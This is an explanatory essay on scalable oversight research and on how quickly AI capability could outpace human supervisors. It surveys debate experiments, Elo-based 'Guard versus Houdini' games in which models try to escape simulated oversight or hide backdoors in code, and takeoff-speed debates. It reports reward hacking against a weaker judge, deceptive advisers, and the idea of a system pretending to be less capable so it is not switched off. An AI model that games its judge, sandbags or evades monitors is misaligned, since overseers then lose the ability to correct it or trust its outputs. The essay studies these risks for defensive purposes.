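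Throughout the experiment, the copies received a score for each idea from a server that had the correct answers. Nobody could build such a server for a task that people can't grade. The experiment therefore shows that AI systems can search for supervision methods very quickly when feedback is perfect, but it doesn't show how well they would search without perfect feedback.

### Two debaters and a judge who hasn't read the story

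In weak-to-strong training, researchers leave the supervisor unchanged and hope that the student will do better. Another approach is to try to improve the supervisor's judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable human judge. Each has a motive to expose the other's false claims. If refuting a lie is easier than defending it, both debaters do best by telling the truth.

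In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two debaters who could read the story each argued for one answer over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

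| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | about 92% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% expected |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last figure for people comes from an earlier study of the same questions, because Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges who had read the stories. If that figure is right, a debate helped human judges nearly as much as reading a story of about 7,000 words or word fragments would have.

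Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. In debates, persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. If both results held generally, people could still judge debaters as they became more capable, but advisers working alone would become more dangerous as they became more capable.

However, as Khan and colleagues point out, the judges were as capable as the debaters except that they lacked the text, and they could get the sentence they needed from a verified quotation. A gap in information is easier to close than a gap in ability, since a quotation won't help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

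### Judges who can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI judges evaluate arguments from a model that was usually stronger than they were. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science questions, and in some of them the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

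Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with a single adviser favors debate, because they made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few people would use a model that was wrong that often, so the researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When a debater chose its own answer and faced an opponent, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a correct answer than they were with the single adviser, but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

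The single adviser matters because someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer usually has only that model to question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested AI judges on claims about Covid and climate change, found that a single adviser offered larger gains than debate but also greater risks. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

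In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

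In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

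The successful pairs were also the most capable, so with five pairs Elasky and colleagues can't rule out that general ability explains the difference. Their result gives organisations two things to measure before they rely on debate: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge still does its own checking. They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

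Very weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus for the judge to verify. The weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. This fits Elasky's account, since a judge who can't evaluate arguments gains little from hearing a second one. But as with correlated second opinions, a consensus protects the judge only if the advisers don't make the same error or have the same aim.

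### Training against a weaker judge

The models in all these debates had already finished training. If developers trained a model on a judge's verdicts, the model would adapt to the judge and might learn to win approval without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself.

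When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could detect the decline because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would have seen only the rising approval and mistaken it for progress.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a critique before deciding. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the judge but without debate had peaked at 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the lack of a collapse afterwards matters more, because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

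The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Training went wrong sooner, but letting the solver answer the critique in a further round made up for most of the loss. The results also depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without that limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Unlike people and AI systems, the judge and the trained model had similar designs and training data.

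*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these methods in production. It also finds no literature on how human overseers could keep up with the large volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce.

### Advisers who lie on purpose

In these experiments, a model argues for a wrong answer either because the researchers assigned it that answer or because it made a mistake. A system that wanted to mislead its overseers might behave quite differently. In one part of their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but with training it soon went back to solving problems correctly because that won more approval. They call this a relatively mild test, and it is probably weak evidence of how a model with lasting reasons of its own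 to deceive would behave.

Human advisers can lie more convincingly, and members of an online forum used them in a chess experiment. A weak player faced a computer opponent and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The organiser chose an opponent that should beat the player but lose to any of the advisers, so the result would depend on whether the player could tell good advice from bad.

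In the first game, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers about 1,500 to 1,600, a gap at which the stronger side would expect to score about 98% head to head. The player won against a computer that made several mistakes, but afterwards was 70% confident that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust. The honest adviser had recommended a winning sacrifice, which the player rejected because it looked like a trick.

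In the second game, the player was a beginner who still struggled with chess notation, and the advisers were rated about 1,900 on a chess website. The beginner lost. The honest adviser called the decisive capture a horrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner played it anyway. The advisers found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead and argued mainly from general principles, which can support bad moves as easily as good ones.

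Two games with different players are only weak evidence, but they illustrate how a widening gap could undermine debate, because the honest side can no longer show the judge the details that prove it right. One critic objected that the beginner's confusion made the second game a poor test. Another replied that people who take advice on a subject they barely understand will also be confused and short of time, so the test should include both.

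### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Most of these studies compare a few pairs of models, so they don't show how quickly supervision deteriorates as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. The researchers had many language models play both roles against each other, then used the results to calculate separate Elo ratings for each model as Guard and as Houdini.

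They then compared these ratings with a measure of general capability. For this they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one, which also gives each model an Elo rating. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a particular game to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some level *g*₁ a model can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, its skill rises in a straight line. Above *g*₂ it already plays as well as the game allows. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the ratings on the lower and upper plateaus, a model with general capability *g* has the game rating

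- *E*₁ if *g* is at most *g*₁;
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂;
- *E*₂ if *g* is at least *g*₂.

The slope *α* is (*E*₂ − *E*₁) / (*g*₂ − *g*₁). If *α* is one half, 100 more points of general capability add 50 points of skill at the game.

To test the idea, the researchers had models write programs for a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Being slightly more capable doesn't help a model that can't understand the rules or one that has already found the winning method. The results showed a plateau in each of these cases and a rise between them, although the weakest models didn't fit this pattern very well.

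Engels and colleagues then applied the method to four games closer to real oversight:

| Game | The overseer's task | How skill changed as models became more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two debaters argue | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
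| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | Overseers improved, escapers stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

On the general scale, voters prefer a model with a 400-point lead about 91% of the time. Some chatbots that people already use are this far apart, and the gap would be well within the range among human chess players. Even so, the overseers would usually fail in three of the four games at this gap.

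The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer who acted at random would almost never win. Because these baselines differ, the percentages can't show which kind of oversight works best.

The differences in slope may be more useful. In Debate and Mafia, gains in general capability helped overseers more than their opponents, while in Backdoor Code they helped the opponents more. The researchers suggest designing oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the opponent does. But the opponents were all instructed to play a part, and they could escape in the simulation by telling a plausible story, without the working computers and money a real escape requires.

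### Chains of overseers

If one overseer can't manage a gap of 400 points, several might divide it. People could trust a weak system to check a slightly stronger one and, if the stronger one passed, use it to check the next. Developers usually have older models when they train new ones, so they could build such a chain. But every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

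Assume for simplicity that both sides gain skill at the same rate, and that the task gives the overseer an advantage of *a* points at every step. It might do so if faults were easier to find than to hide. If *n* equal steps cover a gap of 400 points, the Elo formula gives

success of the whole chain = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

With no advantage, a single 400-point step succeeds 1 / (1 + 10) = 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps makes each check easier, with a 24% chance of success, but both succeed only 0.24 × 0.24 = 6% of the time. With a 300-point advantage, the single step succeeds 36% of the time. Each of the two smaller steps succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time.

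| Overseer's advantage at each step | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 174 points | 21% | 21% | 13% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |

Splitting the gap in two therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, in this example by more than about 174 points. Longer chains can also be worse than short ones. Engels and colleagues prove that, when both slopes equal 1 and the overseer's advantage becomes extremely large, the best number of steps approaches the gap times ln(10)/400. For a 400-point gap that is about 2.3 steps, so even a very favourable task wouldn't justify a long chain.

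The percentages for the four games come from the same kind of calculation, using the slopes and starting levels that the researchers measured and the number of steps that worked best. They ran only the single contests, not the chains, and in a real chain the steps might affect each other. For example, a system that passed its check with a small undetected flaw might be a worse overseer than expected from its rating.

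Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI, and any failure means permanent loss of control. Even if each round had a 99% chance of success, the chance that people would still be in control would fall to one half after 69 rounds.

That calculation assumes that people cannot recover from a failure. Suppose instead that they notice half of all failures in time to fix the system and repeat the step, with the same chance of success on each attempt. A step that succeeds 64% of the time would then eventually succeed 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 78% of the time, and the two-step chain would succeed 61% of the time instead of 41%. The improvement comes from noticing and reversing some failures, since the overseers are no more likely to win any single contest.

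## How long AI systems have stayed within the human range

Chains of overseers, like most safeguards, take time to build and test. How much time people have depends partly on how long AI systems take to go from the level of a weak human performer to above that of the best. Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence, which places the village idiot right next to Einstein, suggests that this will take very little time.

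### Two claims in one picture

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky called the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". A later discussion page, *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, dates the essay to 23 May 2008. Both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein perhaps had a few minor genetic advantages. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the village idiot from Einstein.

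At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that such examples come from science fiction and prove nothing. His better argument is that evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, so their brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

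That argument is about how much room there is above humans. Many readers also took the picture as a prediction that AI would cross the human range quickly. The two claims are independent, since there could be enormous room above Einstein even if engineers needed fifty years to get AI from the village idiot's level to his.

People still disagree about which claim Yudkowsky meant. The essay gives no dates, and the line in the diagram has no units. But in his book chapter from the same year, he imagined AI gradually passing mice and chimpanzees and then going from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. He thought that exact scenario was implausible, mainly because he didn't expect progress to be gradual. A former MIRI employee recalls understanding him at the time to mean days, weeks or months.

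In 2025 a critic who had called the picture obviously wrong took that back after another reader pointed out that it was only about how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky told the critic not to take it back, because he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. He thought the error was small, about five years, or less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also argued that AI had perhaps reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He had also won a bet against Paul Christiano, who expected slower progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

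### Why similar brains need not mean a short path

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that even if all human brains have nearly the same design, it doesn't follow that anyone who can build a mediocre mind should soon be able to build a brilliant one. Her reason is that the smartest people may just have better-working copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A mechanic might take an afternoon to fix a rocket car that crawls because of a broken fuel tank, but an inventor whose first home-made car crawls at the same speed could be two centuries away from building a rocket car.

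Harmful mutations could produce a wide range of human ability however hard it is to engineer a better mind. Suppose a mutation newly appears in a share *u* of births and reduces its carriers' number of children by a share *s*. Natural selection removes carriers as fast as new ones appear once their share of the population is

*u* / *s*.

If a mutation appears in one birth in 100,000 and its carriers have 1% fewer children, about one person in a thousand will carry it. Many such mutations together could leave some people much less able than others. The spread of human ability is poor evidence of how hard it is to design a mind, because neither the mutation rate (*u*) nor the reduction in children (*s*) depends on that difficulty. Grace allows an exception if the most harmful mutations also undo the improvements that are hardest to engineer.

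Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. It implied that an AI might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. He began to doubt it when he saw Grace's records, in which programs took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant. But he thought mutations left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

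He considered whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other purposes. A child whose parents had locked a powerful computer so that it ran only Minecraft could still build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but the calculator would be very slow. Chess players might similarly be able to use only part of their brain's power for chess, with some able to use more than others. This explanation doesn't work for driving, which relies on the seeing and moving that brains evolved to do. Yet in 2017, self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

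Another possibility was that programs are much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

That left the possibility that the human range really is enormous. On a scale Alexander invented, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach 20 and then gains four points a year, it passes the village idiot after 12.5 years and Einstein after 50, so it spends 37.5 years in the human range. Alexander saw a danger in this too, because if evolution raised intelligence that much in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once somebody has the basic design, just as a bigger hydrogen bomb needs only more hydrogen.

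The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* warns that AI systems may pass quickly through the top of the human range. Its example is Einstein, who postulated light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity in 1905 while working full time at a patent office. His brain hadn't needed three times as much training as other physicists' brains. The post concludes that, near his level, a small change in a mind can produce a large gain in what it achieves.

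One reader instead argues that evolution hardly selected people for abstract physics, so a rare person whose brain happens to suit it stands far above the rest. The same reader says developers already tune AI systems for abstract reasoning, so a lucky adjustment would help them less. Another reader objects that Einstein made his discoveries because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else and reached them first, so they are evidence of his rank among physicists but only weak evidence of how capability grows with intelligence.

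Part of the disagreement is only about words. We can say that Einstein was slightly more intelligent than his colleagues and that small differences in intelligence produce large differences in discovery, or that he was vastly more intelligent and discovery is proportional to intelligence. Both descriptions predict the same discoveries. Since nobody has defined a scale of intelligence, the dates when AI systems passed particular human levels are better evidence than distances on that scale.

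### From beginner to champion

Computers took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner at chess to above the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that the same progress took more than 30 years in Go. For recognising the contents of photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports only three years.

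| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, rated about 800 (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the best player (2017) | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet | Better than untrained people (2012) | Better than a trained person (2015) | 3 years |

AI Impacts ends the chess period in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902. It didn't choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that a computer would have the higher rating. The starting point is less certain because it comes from a published graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find.

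If the figures are roughly right, chess programs gained 2,102 points in those 49 years, or about 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of another 656 points in 14 years, or about 47 a year. The average rate of improvement was therefore similar in both periods, and the ratings show no sign that progress slowed near human level or sped up sharply once programs had passed the best human players.

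Progress in Go looked much more sudden near the end. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) mentions several predictions about the limits of machines, including one from that same year that no machine would ever beat a professional of the highest rank. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten any professional without a head start. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. If the human range is measured from the weakest professional to the strongest, AI crossed it in about six months.

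The short time for ImageNet also depends on where the range begins and ends. The task is to look at a photograph and guess its category, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts set the untrained level by having five people try it, and their median score was 81%, or 19% errors. The top of the range was a single person who had practised on a few hundred pictures and made 5.1% errors. The best program went from 15.3% errors in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this task seriously, and the crossing might have taken longer if there had been a champion to beat.

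People who expect fast crossings sometimes say that AI far outstrips humans as soon as it can do a task at all. This is false for chess and Go if "at all" includes doing the task badly, but an employer may care only about when a program becomes good enough to use. A company that could tolerate 10% errors in sorting photographs could not have used the best program of 2012. Three years later, it could have used one that was more accurate than a trained person, cost less and could run without breaks. The company would not have seen a period in which the program and a trained person were equally good.

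### Faster crossings since 2023

Recent AI systems have moved through the human range even faster. GPT-4 did barely better than random guessing on GPQA, a standard test of doctoral-level science questions. Eighteen months later, the best models outperformed experts with doctorates, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). One of these models, DeepSeek's r1, reportedly took only about a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-4, so bigger training runs can't explain the whole improvement.

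FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections alone can't account for the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would have been only about 9% on the others.

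The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-2, the best AI score has risen from 3% to 95%. People can solve every puzzle in its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The best AI score on that test was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model on 3 September: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. Whether AI has reached human level on this test therefore depends on which software counts as part of the AI.

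METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
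| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time, from the UK's AI Security Institute and others, are about four months. A time horizon doesn't show where a system falls in the human range. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours may still be less reliable than that person at such tasks, even if it is far faster.

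Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The highest score was 125.8 in March 2023, about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The last increase equals about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024. As in chess, the top score did not jump suddenly while models were passing human experts on one test after another.

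Neither the index nor the time horizons have levelled off, although one popular explanation of the recent record would lead us to expect a plateau. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, which might take them quickly to roughly human level and then leave them there, because nobody has written examples of superhuman work for them to imitate. Developers now add a good deal of training by trial and error, which may be why there has been no plateau. If imitation did keep models near human level for a while, a system that learned in some other way might not stop there.

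### What a full score hides

Once a system answers nearly every question on a test, the test can no longer show how much better it is than people. The Elo formula makes this clear if we treat each question as an opponent with its own rating. Suppose a test has 43 equally hard questions. A system rated 800 points above them gets each one right with a probability of 1/1.01, and all 43 right with a probability of

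(1/1.01)^43 ≈ 65%.

For a system rated 1,200 points above the questions, the chance of a full score is (1/1.001)^43, or about 96%. By the Elo formula, this system has a tenfold advantage over one rated 400 points lower. Yet both will usually get full marks, and the same would be true if the gap between them were 5,000 points.

A full score on a benchmark doesn't show that a system is ahead of people. People can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, so a system that scores 99.9% is about level with them in how many it solves. A system can also lose marks for correct answers when the answer key has errors.

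METR's measurements have a similar limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The true value could be 20 hours or 100.

Developers can respond by writing harder questions, but somebody has to know the answers. Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other. The best program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above the highest rating any human had reached, so its expected score against a human with that rating would be about 98%. No comparable figure exists for mathematics or programming. A system with a full score on a mathematics or programming test could be moderately or extremely more capable than humans, and overseers would need to know which.

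### Better than champions, worse than researchers

AI systems are also ahead of humans at some kinds of work and behind at others. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These people are near the top of the human range at persuasion, a task where the result is someone else's decision and doesn't depend on an answer key.

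Research turned out differently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

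Two projects are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The original authors may also have been hard to please after spending months on the same question, but they were best placed to spot a weak idea behind competent work. The results fit the general pattern that AI does best where somebody has defined the task and can score the outcome. The choice of which experiment is worth running is much harder to score.

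The order in which AI systems overtake people at different skills could make oversight harder. If systems become better than any human at persuasion while their research is still full of errors, people may need to correct work that the systems can defend very convincingly.

### How long the stay may last

The time AI systems spend within the human range on a task has fallen from decades in chess and Go to three years for ImageNet and 18 months for GPQA. The trend is probably real, since general-purpose models now improve at many tasks at once and developers spend far more on them. But the figures exaggerate it, partly because the chess figure covers the range from beginners to the best player in the world, while the GPQA figure covers only the range from guessing to an ordinary expert. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks just beyond what current systems can do, so systems will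 do well on some of them soon after release.

By October 2026, AI systems had been within the human range across a broad range of work for about three and a half years if they entered it with GPT-4, or roughly two if Yudkowsky is right that they entered it with GPT-4o or o1. They hadn't clearly left it, given the rejected research. This counts heavily against the prediction of a crossing in days or weeks, at least for systems that human researchers improve. It gives little support to Alexander's 37 years or Barak's estimate of about twenty, because both assumed steady progress at a much slower pace. A total of several years, with the time left shrinking as models improve, fits the record better than weeks or decades.

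An average over years can hide abrupt steps like AlphaGo Zero's three days of training, although the method behind that program came from decades of research. People who oversee AI systems receive new models one at a time, and each may be much more capable than the one they had learned to supervise.

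## Models of how fast the gap could widen

People did nearly all the research behind AI progress in past decades. If AI systems take over much of that research, past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, because that is intellectual work too. It could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

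*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage but argues that the explosion might not follow, because improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose each generation of AI does research 10% faster than the one before, but producing each new generation takes 20% more research than producing the last. Each generation then takes about 9% longer to arrive than the one before, even though machines do all the designing.

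AI companies now call Good's loop "recursive self-improvement". According to a note published by METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from AI systems to AI research, while others use it only for research that no longer needs people. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress speeds up even if nobody adds more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

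### Whether weaker versions come first

Good began with a machine that already surpasses people. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about the years before such a machine exists. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected change over decades, Yudkowsky predicted a takeoff lasting between a few hours and a few years. Christiano revived the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the exchange.

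Christiano made a testable forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require 19% annual growth, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

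His main reason is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a year earlier. A slightly worse version of something enormously valuable is still worth a lot of money. Companies would therefore invest heavily in AI systems below human level, sell them, and look for every easy improvement. By the time someone reached human level, rivals would have similar systems, and no easy improvement would be left that could put one project suddenly ahead.

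Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on a graph and still have abrupt effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

Yudkowsky also gave two reasons why the economy might provide no warning. Governments can keep useful AI off the market for years, so a much more dangerous system might exist in a laboratory before people can buy a self-driving car. A system that expected people to switch it off might pretend to be less capable than it was. In both cases, economic growth would look ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe.

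He also doubts that every invention has a useful weaker version. The Wright brothers didn't enlarge a plane that had almost flown, and no fission bomb with a tenth of the power preceded the one dropped on Hiroshima. Christiano can answer with ships, computers and chess engines, which all improved step by step. Both lists are easy to extend, so the examples mostly show that both patterns occur.

The discussion of chimpanzees and humans was more useful, because Christiano gave a reason why that jump in ability might not happen again. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. Alexander compares this to a company that forgets to have a sales department. When it starts one, sales shoot up overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want their systems to be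 useful, so they are unlikely to miss such large gains for long.

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that progress in general ability should look different when people aim for it deliberately, but he didn't think this guaranteed a long period of nearly general systems with modest effects. Christiano's argument is strong for abilities that companies can measure and sell, such as programming, but weaker for an ability that nobody knows how to measure or has thought of pursuing.

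The record so far supports Christiano on investment. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading AI companies grows two- to threefold, even though AI has not yet clearly surpassed human researchers. The effect on output has been much smaller. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation of little economic warning, but Christiano's four-year doubling could still come.

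Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined chip designers who think a million times faster than people. Human engineers needed about a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, and these designers could do the same amount of thinking in 47 seconds. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Progress would then speed up in stages, but the stages could still be short. Their length depends on how much AI systems help with research and how quickly the research gets harder.

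### From a fifth of jobs to all of them

In a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do 100%. A job counts once an AI is clever enough for it, even if the necessary robot or office software doesn't exist yet.

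Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the amount of computation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. In the model, investors buy more chips as AI becomes more impressive, engineers improve the chips and the software, and AI systems do a growing share of the research on both.

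The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated this gap by comparing GPT-4's training, which took about 10^24 operations, with an earlier forecast that human-level AI would take about 10^35. GPT-4 seemed well short of doing 20% of jobs, so he subtracted three factors of ten from the difference, leaving a gap of at most eight or nine. At the low end, the brains of the least and most able people differ by less than one factor of ten. Davidson settled on a range from one to nine factors of ten, with about four the most likely.

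If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take four years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. Help from AI systems would shorten this. Davidson's median estimate is that going from AI that can do a fifth of human work to AI that can do all of it would take 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expects AI systems to become far better than professionals at nearly all mental work within another 1 to 12 months. Even his gradual takeoff would therefore take only about four years in total.

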